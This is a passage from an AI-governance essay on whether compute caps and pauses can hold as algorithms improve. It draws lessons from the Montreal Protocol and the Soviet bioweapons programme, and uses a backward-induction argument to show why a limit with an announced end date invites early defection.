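Limits on training computation also weaken as algorithms improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation as a basis for slowing AI, because much of the acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A secret project with a fraction f of the leader's computation would then catch up with a leader who had paused after

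8 × log₂(1/f) months

That is about 27 months for a project with a tenth of the computation and 53 for one with a hundredth. The estimate's confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, so the first figure could be from 17 to 47 months. A pause might slow the improvement by leaving researchers less computation for experiments, while AI researchers might speed it up.

An agency could keep lowering the cap, but at this rate it would have to divide the cap by about 2.8 every year. After five years, a cap of 10^27 operations would have fallen to about 5.5 × 10^24. The agency would then have to inspect many more organisations, some of them with no interest in building dangerous AI.

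### CFCs and biological weapons

Governments have restrained some profitable technologies. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Baxter stresses that regulators could measure CFC production, and sees the concentrated supply of advanced chips as the AI equivalent. Manufacturers also had good substitutes for CFCs, so complying cost them little. When factories in eastern China secretly resumed making one of the chemicals in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air, and emissions fell after the authorities intervened.

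Biological weapons show how a ban can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them, then secretly expanded its programme and kept it going for nearly two decades. The convention had no inspection system, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

AI shares features with both. A large data centre is hard to hide, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But researchers can work on better algorithms in an ordinary office, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret projects would be frightening. Narrow tools are also better substitutes for general agents in some jobs than in others. A narrow weather model is an excellent substitute in hurricane forecasting, but a company that wants its accounts done overnight has no equally good alternative.

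### Temporary and permanent limits

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. A short restriction gives algorithms less time to improve and governments less time to change their minds. It could also be long enough to help, as Amodei believes even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

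However, an announced end date could lead both firms to break the limit from the start. Suppose the two firms face the choice in the table's first column every year, and each will break the limit for good once the other does. A firm that breaks it gains 5 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year, so if the limit has no end date, the firm should keep to it. If the limit expires after five years, both firms have a reason to break it in the fifth. Neither then has anything to lose by breaking it in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

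A limit that lasted until developers could show their systems were safe would avoid this. But somebody has to judge the evidence, and Carlsmith points out that international inspectors might need to see a country's most valuable AI secrets to do so. The leading country would worry that the inspectors would pass those secrets to its rivals.

A temporary pause in training may also be easier to hold than a temporary restriction to tools. Inspectors can look for any large training run, without having to decide whether the resulting model is too general or too autonomous. A country that abandoned the pause would probably need months to train a better model, which would give others time to respond. Under a restriction to tools, companies could keep training very capable advisers, and a country that wanted agents could turn those advisers into agents within days by adding a scaffold.
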